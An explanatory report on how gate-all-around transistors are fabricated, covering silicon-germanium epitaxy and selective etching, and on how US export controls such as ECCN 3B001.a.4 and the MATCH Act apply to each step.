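# Export controls on the fabrication steps of gate-all-around transistors

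## How a gate-all-around transistor is built and how US export controls work

A gate-all-around (GAA) transistor is an electronic switch whose control electrode, the gate, surrounds the silicon that carries the current. It is replacing the FinFET, the standard design since the early 2010s, in the newest logic chips. Logic chips, which process data rather than store it as memory chips do, include the processors that train and run AI models.

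Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of design software, machines and know-how for gate-all-around (GAA) transistors, mainly to limit China's access. Like most export controls, these rely on a list of sensitive goods and a list of destinations of concern, but they describe the goods in more detail than usual. A chipmaking tool can need a license because of what it does in one of the many hundreds of steps a wafer goes through, such as growing silicon-germanium in a particular way or removing it without damaging the silicon next to it. Whether it makes sense to control a step depends on what the step does for the transistor and on who else needs that step.

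### The gate and the leakage problem

A transistor has a source, a channel and a drain in a row, and a gate separated from the channel by a very thin insulator. A voltage on the gate draws charge into the channel, so current flows from source to drain. Without that voltage, an energy barrier at the source end holds the charge back. A large chip has tens of billions of transistors, so even a tiny current leaking past each barrier adds up to a lot of wasted power and heat.

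The drain also carries a voltage, and its electric field extends into the channel. In a long channel, the field fades before it reaches the barrier, but in a short one it is still strong enough to lower the barrier, so the transistor leaks while nominally off. At room temperature, leakage increases tenfold for about every 60 millivolts the barrier drops, so a 120-millivolt drop increases it about a hundredfold.

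A standard approximation gives the distance over which the drain's field dies away:

λ = √( (ε_Si / ε_ox) × t_Si × t_ox / n )

Here t_Si is the thickness of the channel, t_ox is the thickness of the insulator, the two ε are the permittivities of the materials (a measure of how each responds to an electric field), and n is the number of sides of the channel that the gate covers. Leakage stays tolerable as long as the channel is several times longer than λ. For a channel 5 nm thick and an insulator equivalent to 1 nm of silicon dioxide, the permittivity ratio is 3, and λ is 3.9 nm with the gate on one side and 1.9 nm with the gate on four sides. The four-sided gate therefore allows a channel about half as long for the same leakage.

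That figure is slightly optimistic for real GAA transistors. Their channels are usually flat sheets, much wider than they are thick, and the narrow edges add little to the gate's control, so the two-sided figure of 2.7 nm is probably closer. The gate also controls a tall FinFET channel mainly from two sides. With a sheet, the gate can also control the bottom of the channel, which it cannot reach in a fin because the fin joins the wafer there. A sheet's thickness is set by growing a film, and fabs can keep that thickness more uniform than the width of an etched fin.

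*Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), an export rule on GAA design software, gives a shorter version of this reasoning. The rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers these controls. BIS added that lower stray capacitance allows chips to run 50 percent faster than "bulk" technologies. That is an imprecise baseline, so the figure doesn't show the gain over a current FinFET.

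### From planar transistors to stacked nanosheets

Until the early 2010s nearly all logic chips used planar transistors. The channel lay just under the surface of the wafer with the gate on top, and below it was plenty of silicon that the gate barely controlled. The FinFET stands the channel up as a thin fin and drapes the gate over three sides. Intel brought it to market around 2012, at its 22 nm node, and other manufacturers followed at 16 and 14 nm. (A node is the name of a process generation; the number no longer matches any measured dimension.)

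Current flows along the faces of a fin, so a designer who wants more of it needs taller fins, which are hard to etch straight, or more fins, which come only in whole numbers. A nanosheet transistor lays the channel flat again and stacks several of them, with gate material surrounding each one. The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering says this gives more total channel width, and so more current, in the same area of chip. Designers can also vary the width of the sheets from one circuit to the next, at least where the fab has extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the finest patterning method in production. However, laying the channel flat puts the current on a different crystal plane of the silicon, where positive charge carriers move less easily.

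### The fabrication sequence

Most of the process carries over from the FinFET. The table lists the steps in order, from bare wafer to a transistor ready for wiring.

| Step | What the fab does | Compared with a FinFET |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grow the stack | Grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium by epitaxy, which continues the crystal structure of the wafer beneath. The silicon will become the nanosheets; the silicon-germanium is sacrificial. | New |
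| 2. Cut the fins | Cuts the stack into upright strips with an anisotropic etch, one that works mainly downward. | Harder: the two materials etch differently |
| 3. Form a dummy gate | Lays a bar of polysilicon across the strips to hold the place of the real gate, then etches away the stack on either side, which exposes the ends of the layers. | Similar |
| 4. Recess the silicon-germanium | Eats a short way into the silicon-germanium from those ends with an isotropic etch, one that works in all directions, including sideways. | New |
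| 5. Form inner spacers | Fills the notches with an insulator, which will separate the gate from the source and drain. | New |
| 6. Grow source and drain | Grows doped crystal outward from the exposed ends of the silicon sheets. | Harder: growth starts from several separate edges |
| 7. Remove the dummy gate | Etches out the polysilicon and leaves an open trench. | Similar |
| 8. Release the channels | Removes the rest of the silicon-germanium with a second isotropic etch. The nanosheets now hang between source and drain. | New |
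| 9. Deposit dielectric and metal | Coats every face of every sheet with insulator and then with work-function metal, which sets the voltage at which the transistor switches on. | Harder: the undersides are out of sight, in gaps a few nanometers wide |
| 10. Make contacts | Opens holes down to the source, drain and gate and fills them with metal. | Harder, mostly because everything is smaller |

All four new steps exist because of the silicon-germanium, which the fab grows to hold the sheets apart and later has to remove completely from between them.

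FinFET fabs already grow silicon-germanium, in the source and drain of one of the two transistor types on a chip, and already do selective etching. GAA transistors require better performance from the same kinds of machine. A regulator who wants to control GAA tools without restricting similar ones therefore has to write a measurable property into the rule. For an etching tool, the obvious candidate is etch selectivity, the rate at which the etch removes its target divided by the rate at which it removes the material it should leave alone.

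The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) distinguishes between isotropic and anisotropic etching. BIS wrote that GAA transistors need highly selective lateral etching, which requires isotropic tools; these are used in steps 4 and 8. It described anisotropic etching as critical for GAA too, but noted that FinFET manufacturers also use it to straighten fins and to pattern and remove dummy gates. BIS controls both kinds of tool. A license requirement for anisotropic tools affects FinFET production as much as GAA production. The agency may welcome that, but it makes the control less specific to GAA than the label "GAA control" suggests.

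Good tools for every step are not enough for a working process, because errors in one step can cause defects in another. Nicolas Loubet of IBM explained in Semiconductor Engineering that the recess in step 4 sets the length of the gate and how far it overlaps the source and drain. If the recess has a rounded, half-moon profile, the release etch four steps later can break through and leave the source or drain touching gate metal. Eric Miller, who manages plasma etch research at IBM, said of step 2 that each sheet behaves electrically as its own transistor. A stack with sloping walls therefore behaves like several slightly different transistors wired together. Fabs correct for these problems by adjusting the settings of one tool to suit the next, and the knowledge they accumulate in doing so is a separate target for export control.

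### Who makes GAA chips in volume

Three companies, Samsung, TSMC and Intel, say they make GAA logic in volume. The industry had expected to switch to GAA at the 3 nm node, but only Samsung did, announcing in June 2022 that it had begun production. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, kept the FinFET for 3 nm. It reported that its first nanosheet process, N2, entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025. Intel announced in October 2025 that its 18A process was going into high-volume production in Arizona that year. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, has built prototype GAA transistors and is targeting 2027 for mass production.

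The companies use different names for broadly the same structure. Intel calls its version RibbonFET and Samsung calls its version Multi-Bridge-Channel FET. This is presumably why BIS's etching rules refer to GAA transistors "and similar 3D structures with different brand names".

### How the export controls work

US export controls cover goods, software and "technology", the regulations' term for the information needed to develop or produce something. The starting point for commercial items with possible military uses is the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3B001, the 3 stands for electronics, the B for production equipment, and 001 for the entry on chipmaking tools. Further letters and digits identify specific items, such as 3B001.c.1.a for isotropic dry etching tools. A D in second place means software and an E means technology,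 so 3E905 covers technology for making GAA chips.

Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability. Those reasons and the destination usually determine whether an export needs a license. BIS sorts countries into groups for this purpose. Group A:1 consists largely of US allies and partners. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules generally treat Macau like China.

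When an export needs a license, BIS judges the application under a policy stated in advance. Under a presumption of denial, BIS rejects the application unless the applicant gives a strong reason for an exception. A presumption of approval means BIS grants the license unless there is a strong reason to refuse, and case-by-case review starts with no presumption. The 2024 rule on etching tools and GAA know-how applies a presumption of approval to countries in group A:1, a presumption of denial to China and the other countries in groups D:1 and D:5, and case-by-case review to all others.

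License review policies can change while the list stays the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain AI chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips still needed a license, but the odds of getting one had changed.

Many of these tools come from the Netherlands and Japan, where US law does not ordinarily apply. The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to extend its jurisdiction to certain foreign-made goods if their makers used specified American technology, software or tools. There are several such rules, each for a particular combination of item, destination and buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created new ones for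 chipmaking equipment, including equipment containing chips that could not have been produced without US technology. One of them applies to designated companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations that face special license requirements.

A license exception called Implemented Export Controls lets listed items move without individual licenses to and among countries that adopt matching controls. This gives allies a practical reason to copy the US rules.

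### Controlling a step or controlling a fab

BIS uses two triggers for controls on chipmaking tools. A process-step control depends on what the tool can do. If its design meets the technical description in the list, shipping it to a covered destination requires a license, whoever the buyer is. A node-based control depends on what the destination fab makes. Even an ordinary tool needs a license if the exporter knows that it will go to a facility producing "advanced-node" chips, a legal category that for logic includes the 16/14 nm generation and everything newer, along with all non-planar transistors.

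Suppose that one Chinese fab makes 28 nm planar chips and another makes 7 nm FinFETs. An exporter needs a license to send either fab an epitaxy tool that fits the silicon-germanium entry in 3B001. A lower-grade tool from entry 3B991, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not generally control for export to China, needs a license only for the second fab. BIS (2023) confirmed to a commenter that an exporter has to apply for a license if it knows that covered equipment will be used to produce chips in China but does not know which generation of chip.

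In practice the two triggers overlap, because the buyer's identity strongly affects whether BIS grants a license that the fabrication step requires. BIS requires a license to sell the epitaxy tools to any Chinese buyer, but it reviews the application case by case if nothing about the buyer would have required a license on its own. The 28 nm fab in the example therefore has a fair chance of getting its tool.

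### The rules in order

The GAA controls arrived piecemeal, with design software first, then tools, then know-how.

- August 2022: BIS added ECCN 3D006, for software specially designed for developing GAA chips, after the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral export-control group, had agreed on it. The entry took effect on October 14.
- October 2022: BIS issued its first broad package on AI chips and chipmaking tools for China, including the node-based control on fabs.
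- October 2023: BIS rewrote the tool entries by process step, adding silicon-germanium epitaxy, selective etching and several kinds of atomic layer deposition, a method that coats hidden surfaces evenly.
- September 2024: BIS created ECCN 3E905 for GAA know-how and extended the license requirement for some dry etching tools to the whole world.
- December 2024: BIS added further tool controls and the foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment.
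- January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out new checks for foundries and packaging companies that handle advanced chips.
- January 2026: BIS relaxed its review policy for some AI chips, as described above.
- November 2026: BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in foreign data centers and tightened its rules for foundries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

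Among the tools for GAA steps, the worldwide license requirement of September 2024 covers the dry etchers in 3B001.c.1.a and c.1.c. It does not cover the epitaxy, wet etching or deposition tools, for which the October 2023 rule had required a license only to Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS added the design-software entry in August 2022 after a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members decide unanimously. It imposed the October 2022 package and the 2023 tool entries before any such agreement. In September 2024 it again acted without one, this time alongside several partner governments.

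The later entries on the list concern chips, data centers and the conduct of foundries. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from mid-2026, dates the last substantive update of the equipment controls to December 2024. Through the MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, Congress is trying to take over some of the work on these controls. The act would write the existing tool controls into statute, so that no administration could drop them on its own, and would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt equivalent controls within 150 days.

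The bill barely addresses individual GAA steps. It originally would have banned sending two classes of tool anywhere in China, but an amendment removed cryogenic etching tools and left only immersion lithography machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Its other main provision names five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the foundry SMIC, and would restrict sales and servicing at all their fabs. Congressional leaders cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defense package in early December 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but both chambers still had to pass the package.

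## Growing the silicon and silicon-germanium layers

Making a GAA transistor takes two rounds of epitaxy. The first grows the stack of silicon and silicon-germanium layers on the bare wafer, and a later one grows the source and drain. Both use the same kind of reactor, in which gases containing silicon and germanium flow over a hot wafer and break down at its surface, leaving atoms that line up with the crystal below.

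Only the stack is new with GAA, and this matters for the export control, which describes a machine that could do either job.

### The stack and its germanium content

On a bare wafer, all the exposed surface is silicon crystal, so the reactor can deposit everywhere. The difficulty is in the layers themselves, because the thickness of each silicon layer becomes the thickness of a nanosheet, which affects leakage, and the silicon-germanium layers set the size of the gaps that must later hold insulator and gate metal.

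*Epitaxial Si/SiGe Multi-Stacks* (Loo, Akula and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed measurements from imec, a Belgian research center for chip technology. The stacks were grown for the complementary FET (CFET), a proposed successor to GAA that puts one type of transistor on top of the other. Across a 300 mm wafer, layer thickness had a relative standard deviation below 1.3 percent. For a layer 10 nm thick, 1.3 percent is 0.13 nm, about the distance between neighboring planes of atoms in silicon. Within batches of 24 wafers, the thickest and thinnest stacks differed by 0.9 to 1.3 percent, and weekly checks over four months showed a spread of 1.7 percent.

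The main choice in designing a stack is how much germanium to put in the sacrificial layers. The atoms in a germanium crystal sit about 4.2 percent farther apart than those in silicon, and for a mixture the mismatch is roughly proportional to the germanium fraction x:

mismatch ≈ 4.2% × x

A layer with 30 percent germanium would be about 1.3 percent wider than the silicon beneath it if it were free to expand. A thin layer stays squeezed to fit the silicon, and the crystal continues unbroken. But the squeezing stores elastic energy, which grows with the layer's thickness and with the square of the mismatch. Past a critical thickness, the layer relaxes by forming misfit dislocations, lines along which the rows of atoms no longer match up. These defects can spoil the transistors built on them.

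Using less germanium would avoid the problem, but the later etches depend on germanium to remove the sacrificial layers faster than the nanosheets. Lowering the germanium content tends to make the etch less selective, according to researchers at IBM and the toolmaker TEL whose work Semiconductor Engineering described.

A small increase in germanium can be enough to cause defects. In experiments at imec, Loo and colleagues compared two stacks with the same nominal layer thicknesses, one with 18 percent germanium in its sacrificial layers and the other with 24 percent. The 18 percent stack stayed fully strained, while the 24 percent stack had misfit dislocations at several places on the wafer. By the square law, the increase from 18 to 24 percent raises the energy stored in the sacrificial layers by about 78 percent. The threshold applies only to this design. A CFET stack also contains layers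 with much more germanium, 38 percent here, which the fab later replaces with insulation. An ordinary GAA stack doesn't need those layers and can probably tolerate more germanium in its sacrificial layers.

Even the good stacks had dislocations near the edge of the wafer. The germanium content there was 1 to 1.5 percent lower than elsewhere, which should have made dislocations less likely, but the edge itself reduces the thickness at which a layer relaxes. A fab would presumably lose some chips there.

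The boundaries between layers also have to be sharp, or the etch will not have a clear place to stop. While silicon grows on top of silicon-germanium, some germanium atoms keep moving up to the new surface and end up in the silicon. Loo and colleagues measured the blurring by fitting an S-shaped curve to the contrast in electron microscope images:

f(z) = b + C / (1 + e^(±(z − z₀)/τ))

Here z is the height in the stack, z₀ is the position of the boundary, and b and C set the contrast on either side. The boundary width is defined as 4τ, the distance over which the contrast goes from about 12 to 88 percent of the full step. Boundaries with silicon on top were slightly less sharp than those with silicon-germanium on top, as expected if germanium is moving upward.

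### Low temperature and a clean surface

Layers grow slowly if the wafer is too cool. Heat speeds growth but also makes atoms more mobile, so if the wafer is too hot, silicon-germanium gathers into islands instead of forming a flat layer, boundaries between layers blur, and strained layers relax more easily. The imec team used a temperature they called relatively high to get acceptable growth rates from conventional gases, and still kept layers with up to about 40 percent germanium flat. A wafer with one channel in each half of the CFET stack took 25 to 37 minutes from loading to unloading, and one with three in each half took 32 to 49 minutes.

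The choice of gas involves a similar compromise. Dichlorosilane gives the sharpest boundaries but deposits silicon much more slowly than silane at these temperatures. More reactive gases would allow cooler growth, which might remove the dislocations at the wafer edge. However, they can react before they reach the wafer and drop amorphous particles on it, which can start new dislocations.

Silicon exposed to air soon forms a thin layer of oxide, which has to be removed before growth because atoms that land on it have no crystal to line up with. The imec team removed the oxide from some wafers by heating them above 1,000 °C, and from others with hydrofluoric acid followed by a bake at 800 to 900 °C in the epitaxy reactor.

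The bake can also cause damage. Some of the imec stacks sat on a phosphorus-doped layer, and a poorly chosen cleaning treatment let phosphorus rise into the stack. A treatment with a better-chosen amount of heat clearly suppressed this, although the comparison is slightly imperfect because the doped layer in that sample started with only about half as much phosphorus.

By the time the fab grows the source and drain, the wafer carries small structures that high temperatures can deform. When researchers at the Institute of Microelectronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (IMECAS) baked etched trenches above 850 °C, silicon and germanium atoms moved from the walls to the bottom, and the trenches lost their shape. Too much heat can also blur the boundaries between layers in a finished stack. A fab therefore has good reason to want a chamber for source and drain growth that can clean the surface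 with little heat.

### Growing the source and drain only on silicon

Source and drain growth has to be selective, meaning that the film grows on the exposed silicon but not on the insulators that are now also on the wafer. A conducting film on the insulators could connect parts of the transistor that have to stay separate. Arriving atoms extend the existing crystal on silicon, but on an insulator they first have to form small clusters, which are easier to remove. The usual method is to add hydrogen chloride, which etches while the other gases deposit. At the right pressure, it removes the clusters faster than they form, while the crystal on the silicon keeps growing.

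Strain is useful in the source and drain, unlike in the stack. In a p-type transistor, positive charge carries the current, and silicon-germanium in the source and drain can squeeze the channel so that this charge moves more easily. Chipmakers therefore want a lot of germanium in the source and drain of these transistors.

*Physics-Guided Exponential Model Design* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the IMECAS group tried to fill narrow trenches with germanium-rich material while keeping the insulators bare. They used dichlorosilane, germane (a gas that supplies germanium) and hydrogen chloride. Too much hydrogen chloride stopped all growth, while too little let film cover the whole wafer. Slightly too little left scraps of film on the insulators. Silicon-germanium also forms more readily on silicon nitride than on silicon dioxide, so some settings cleared the oxide but left the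 nitride coated.

To find the right settings, the group used a simple model:

y = y₀ − A₀ e^(−B₀x)

Here y is the germanium content, x is a setting such as the pressure of hydrogen chloride or the ratio of germane to dichlorosilane, and y₀ is the limit that y approaches. A₀ and B₀ determine how far below the limit the curve starts and how quickly it rises. One of the fitted curves starts at 26 percent germanium with no hydrogen chloride and levels off at 41 percent. Another nears its limit once the gas ratio reaches 0.1, so adding more germane barely raises the germanium content, and the operator has to change the hydrogen chloride or the temperature instead. More hydrogen chloride also slows the layer's growth.

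The fits all have an R² above 0.99, where 1 would be perfect, but this is weak evidence that the model can predict results in a new structure. A curve with three adjustable constants will usually pass close to a small set of smoothly varying points, and the group took much of the data from papers published between 2002 and 2004. The formula also has no term for temperature, although the group found that cooler growth raised the germanium content substantially. None of the published curves has a ceiling above 41.4 percent germanium, yet the group reached 50 percent on flat wafers and more than that in trenches. The model may well have helped the group choose which setting to change next, but it did not predict the final germanium content.

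For the trench experiments, Li and colleagues grew three pairs of silicon and silicon-germanium layers, with 30 percent germanium and a total thickness of about 100 nm, on 200 mm wafers. They then etched trenches about 60 nm wide through the stack. In an early attempt the material closed over before the trench was full and left a void. The group's explanation is that atoms on a surface travel a typical distance

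λ = √(D × τ)

before they leave it or settle, where D is how fast they diffuse and τ is how long they stay on the surface. Below about 650 °C, this distance is much shorter than the width of the trench, so few atoms reach the bottom. The group solved the problem by gradually increasing the germane ratio and the hydrogen chloride during growth. That slowed deposition, which gave atoms more time to move down, and etched away much of what had stuck to the walls.

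The filled trenches had no voids, and the group saw no growth on either insulator. Germanium content averaged about 46 percent and peaked at about 58 percent, although the measurement method is only semi-quantitative. Microscope images still showed signs of planar defects.

The experiment did achieve selective epitaxy, but in a structure that was easier to fill than a GAA source or drain. The group did not form inner spacers, so crystal could grow from the silicon-germanium in the trench walls as well as from the silicon. In a GAA transistor, insulator covers the ends of the silicon-germanium, so crystal has to grow from separate silicon edges and join up. The space is also much smaller. Gates in current GAA processes repeat roughly every 50 nm, less than the width of one of these trenches. Leading logic fabs use 300 mm wafers. The group also did not build a working transistor in this experiment.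 Li and colleagues do not name the reactor or its maker, so the paper doesn't show whether the work depended on a tool that the United States now controls.

### What ECCN 3B001.a.4 covers

The main US control on this equipment is entry 3B001.a.4. When the Bureau of Industry and Security added it in October 2023, it covered tools that were designed to grow a specified material and met three further conditions. By August 2026, eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the current online text of the regulations, listed only two further conditions.

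| Feature | October 2023 | August 2026 | What it does for the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Silicon or silicon-germanium, with or without added carbon | Silicon or silicon-germanium | Covers both the stack and the source and drain |
| Transfer between steps | Several chambers, with high vacuum or an inert atmosphere between steps | No longer required | Keeps a cleaned surface from oxidizing before growth |
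| Cleaning | At least one preclean chamber | At least one preclean chamber | Removes oxide and residue that would disrupt the crystal |
| Temperature | Deposition at 685 °C or below | Deposition chamber designed to operate at 685 °C or below | Limits blurring, relaxation and damage to existing structures |

A tool must still meet every remaining condition to fall under the entry. The change probably came with the December 2024 equipment rule, since the text on govinfo (2024) lists 3B001 among the entries that rule amended.

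The deleted condition was strict, requiring either a vacuum of 0.01 pascals or less or an inert atmosphere in which water and oxygen each had a partial pressure below 0.01 pascals. Oxygen in ordinary air has a partial pressure about two million times higher. BIS had justified the entry mainly by this feature, writing that the equipment used vacuum or inert-environment technology to keep growth clean and controlled. Removing the condition closed a loophole for toolmakers, because a machine with a slightly poorer vacuum between its chambers would otherwise have escaped the entry even if it grew good crystal.

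The temperature limit has no such obvious physical basis. BIS did not explain why it chose 685 °C, and nothing in the imec or IMECAS results changes abruptly there. The wording also leaves some doubt about reactors that work over a wide temperature range. A chamber designed to run anywhere from 500 to 1,100 °C presumably falls under the entry, since that range includes temperatures below the limit. It is less clear whether the entry covers a chamber sold for hotter work that a fab later runs at 650 °C, because coverage depends on what the maker designed the chamber to do.

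A related entry covers tools that remove surface oxide or contamination by a dry process before the next step. In 2023 this entry was 3B001.p.3. The same text is now in 3B993.p.3, which BIS controls for regional stability and anti-terrorism reasons but not for national security. Neither version applies to deposition equipment, so a built-in preclean chamber does not by itself bring an epitaxy tool under p.3. A preclean chamber shipped separately does fall under p.3, as BIS noted in 2023, so a supplier cannot avoid all control by selling an epitaxy tool in two parts.

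### Whether the entry singles out GAA

3B001.a.4 does not mention alternating layers, sharp boundaries, germanium content or uniform thickness, the properties that distinguish a GAA stack. Any silicon or silicon-germanium reactor with a preclean chamber and a low-temperature deposition chamber meets the description.

Other chips also contain epitaxial silicon-germanium, so the material is not a sign of GAA production. According to *Shape relaxation of epitaxial mesa for finite-size strain-engineering* (2022), manufacturers have used it in the source and drain or the channel of transistors since the 28 nm node, and it is also used in the bipolar transistors in some communications chips. Older processes may work with hotter growth or simpler cleaning, and so may not need a tool covered by a.4.

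The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that, with limited exceptions, the tools it added in 2023 were used only for non-planar logic, which includes FinFETs, or for logic at 16/14 nm and below. a.4 is reasonably well targeted as a control on advanced logic in general.

The entry may fit the shared step better than the new one, because a preclean chamber is most valuable for the source and drain, when the wafer can no longer take a hot bake. The stack starts on a bare wafer, which the imec team prepared with wet chemistry and a bake in the growth reactor. A reactor with no preclean chamber could probably grow a GAA stack the same way, and it would fall outside a.4. Production fabs may still prefer a built-in preclean for consistency.

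The lack of a preclean chamber would be a bigger problem for source and drain growth. The IMECAS group cleaned its wafers with hydrofluoric acid and then baked them below 850 °C, which was enough for a test structure. Real GAA devices tolerate less heat and less leftover oxide, so a fab using this approach would probably get more defects. The fab could buy a separate cleaning tool, but that tool would fall under 3B993.p.3, and the wafers might be exposed to air on the way to the reactor.

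A tool that can grow layers only at higher temperatures is a less promising substitute. It could still make plain silicon layers, for which sharp boundaries and strain matter less, but in a GAA stack the extra heat makes islands, blurred boundaries and dislocations more likely. The imec results show that careful work can limit these defects at relatively high temperatures, so 685 °C is better understood as a convenient legal threshold than as the temperature at which stack growth fails.

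Another entry on the list, 3B001.a.1, doesn't fill the gap. It covers tools that grow very uniform layers of materials other than silicon, but BIS reads it as excluding any material that contains silicon, including silicon-germanium. An epitaxy tool that fails one of the conditions in a.4 can drop to 3B991, which covers, for example, computer-controlled reactors that rotate each wafer during growth. The node-based rule still applies to such a tool, so the gap matters most when a Chinese buyer gets a reactor for older chips and later uses it for GAA development.

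A fab could also try to avoid buying a stack-growth tool by buying wafers with the stack already grown. Another company could supply them because the stack goes onto a bare wafer. These wafers probably fall under a much broader entry, 3C001, which covers wafers with multiple epitaxial layers of silicon or germanium, among other materials, and has no threshold for temperature, cleaning or germanium content. BIS controls the wafers under this entry for national security reasons.

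## Etching away the silicon-germanium to free the channels

A fab removes the sacrificial silicon-germanium in two etches. The recess etch removes about 5 nm from the exposed ends of each layer to make room for the inner spacers, and the channel release removes the rest four steps later.

The recess and release etches both work sideways, because each silicon-germanium layer lies under a sheet of silicon, and both must leave that silicon intact. They are difficult for different reasons, and the main US control on these tools fits the release much better than the recess.

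### A shallow etch and a complete one

The hard part of etching the recess is stopping at the right depth. *A Comprehensive Study of NF3-Based Selective Etching Processes* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off. If the recess is too shallow, the spacer is so thin that the gate and the source or drain form a capacitor that slows switching. If it is too deep, resistance rises and the gate loses some control over the channel. The group, at Fudan University in Shanghai, aimed for 5 nm and kept the variation between layers to about 0.3 nm. The recess is etched from both ends of the future gate, so an error of 0.3 nm at each end changes the gate length by 0.6 nm, or 4 percent of a 15 nm gate.

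The end of the recess should also be square. Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Different About Next-Gen Transistors* attributes the half-moon profiles of wet etching to the meniscus that the liquid forms between neighboring sheets. Dry etching forms no meniscus, but researchers at Hitachi still got a rounded front with it.

The release etch has to continue until no silicon-germanium is left, rather than stop at a target depth. Any remaining silicon-germanium keeps the gate from surrounding the sheet, and germanium on the surface can oxidize and create defects that make the transistor switch less sharply. The etch also attacks the silicon and the inner spacers. If it breaks through a spacer, it can quickly etch the germanium-rich source or drain of a p-type transistor.

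### How much silicon the release removes

Etch selectivity matters most in the release because the etch has to travel so far. To free a nanosheet 30 nm wide and 5 nm thick, the etch comes in from both sides, and each front travels 15 nm. The silicon at the edges of the sheet is exposed the whole time, so its top and bottom faces each lose 15 nm divided by the selectivity. At 100:1, that is 0.15 nm per face, or 6 percent of the edge's thickness in total. At 20:1, it is 0.75 nm per face, or 30 percent in total.

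In practice, fabs etch for longer than this, because some layers clear later than others. With this over-etch included, the loss at the edges is

loss per face = (w / 2) × (1 + o) / S

where w is the width of the sheet, S is the selectivity and o is the extra etching time as a fraction of the time needed to clear the layer. An over-etch of 100 percent therefore doubles the loss.

Sheets of different widths on the same chip add to the problem. If the chip also has 80 nm sheets, each etch front has to travel 40 nm to free them, and the 30 nm sheets keep losing silicon until then. The table gives the total silicon lost from both faces at the edges of the 30 nm sheet.

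| Selectivity | No over-etch | 100 percent over-etch | Etched until an 80 nm sheet clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:1 | 1.5 nm (30%) | 3.0 nm (60%) | 4.0 nm (80%) |
| 50:1 | 0.6 nm (12%) | 1.2 nm (24%) | 1.6 nm (32%) |
| 100:1 | 0.3 nm (6%) | 0.6 nm (12%) | 0.8 nm (16%) |
| 300:1 | 0.1 nm (2%) | 0.2 nm (4%) | 0.3 nm (5%) |

A fab can allow for some of the silicon loss by growing thicker sheets. Uneven loss is harder to correct. Narrow sheets lose more than wide ones, and the edges of a sheet lose more than the middle, which the silicon-germanium protects until the end of the etch. The loss also widens the gaps that the gate metal has to fill.

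*Influence of Device Structure and Manufacturing Thermal Budget on Channel Release Module* (2026), also from Fudan, measured these effects. The researchers etched stacks of silicon sheets 10 nm thick with chlorine trifluoride, a gas that reacts with silicon-germanium at room temperature without a plasma. After 50 seconds, the 25 nm wide sheets were free, but about 4 nm of silicon-germanium remained under the 50 nm sheets and more under the 80 nm ones. After 100 seconds, all the sheets were free, but their edges had lost about 1 nm per face. The 25 nm sheets had lost about the same amount in the middle, while the 80 nm sheets had lost 0.48 nm there.

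The researchers calculated a selectivity of 87. At that selectivity, the edges of the 80 nm sheet should lose 40/87 nm, or 0.46 nm, more per face than the middle, which is close to the measured difference of about 0.5 nm. They called the damage low, which is reasonable for a 10 nm sheet, but the same loss at the edges of a 5 nm sheet would remove 40 percent of the thickness there. A production process would need a shorter over-etch or a higher selectivity.

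Two other results show why fabs cannot cut the over-etch to almost nothing. Thin layers etched more slowly than thick ones, advancing 43 nm in 50 seconds in a 10 nm layer and 60 nm in a 25 nm layer, perhaps because gas and reaction products move less easily through a narrow gap. Heat before the etch also slowed it. Half an hour at 700 °C spread germanium into the neighboring silicon, and after 50 seconds of etching a 50 nm sheet still had 6.8 nm of silicon-germanium under it. By the end, the heated samples had lost 0.4 nm more silicon per side than the unheated ones. A fab that uses too much heat earlier in the process therefore needs a better etch.

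### Dry and wet methods

There are several ways to etch sideways. The table draws on the two Fudan papers and on *SiGe Selective Etching to Enable Bottom and Middle Dielectric Isolations*, a conference paper from September 2023 about a commercial etching liquid.

| Method | How it works | Reported selectivity | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot hydrogen chloride | The gas reacts with the layers at 600 to 760 °C | None given | Heat blurs the stack |
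| Direct plasma | Ions and reactive atoms strike the wafer | 1.3 | Ions damage the silicon, and the etch is not fully isotropic |
| Remote plasma | A separate source makes the plasma, and only neutral particles reach the wafer | 49 to about 60 | Can etch unevenly from the top of the stack to the bottom |
| Cyclic remote plasma | Alternates between oxidizing the surface and etching it | 11 to 42 in a stack | Slow |
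| Plasma-free gas | Chlorine trifluoride reacts at room temperature | 87 | Thin layers etch more slowly |
| Wet etching | A liquid dissolves the silicon-germanium | 338, but not against silicon | Rounded recess; sheets can stick together as they dry |

These figures aren't directly comparable. The 87 is for layers with 25 percent germanium, while the cyclic results are for 30 percent. The wet figure compares silicon-germanium with 30 percent germanium to silicon-germanium with 15 percent. Pure silicon would probably etch more slowly than the 15 percent material, so the selectivity against silicon should be at least as high.

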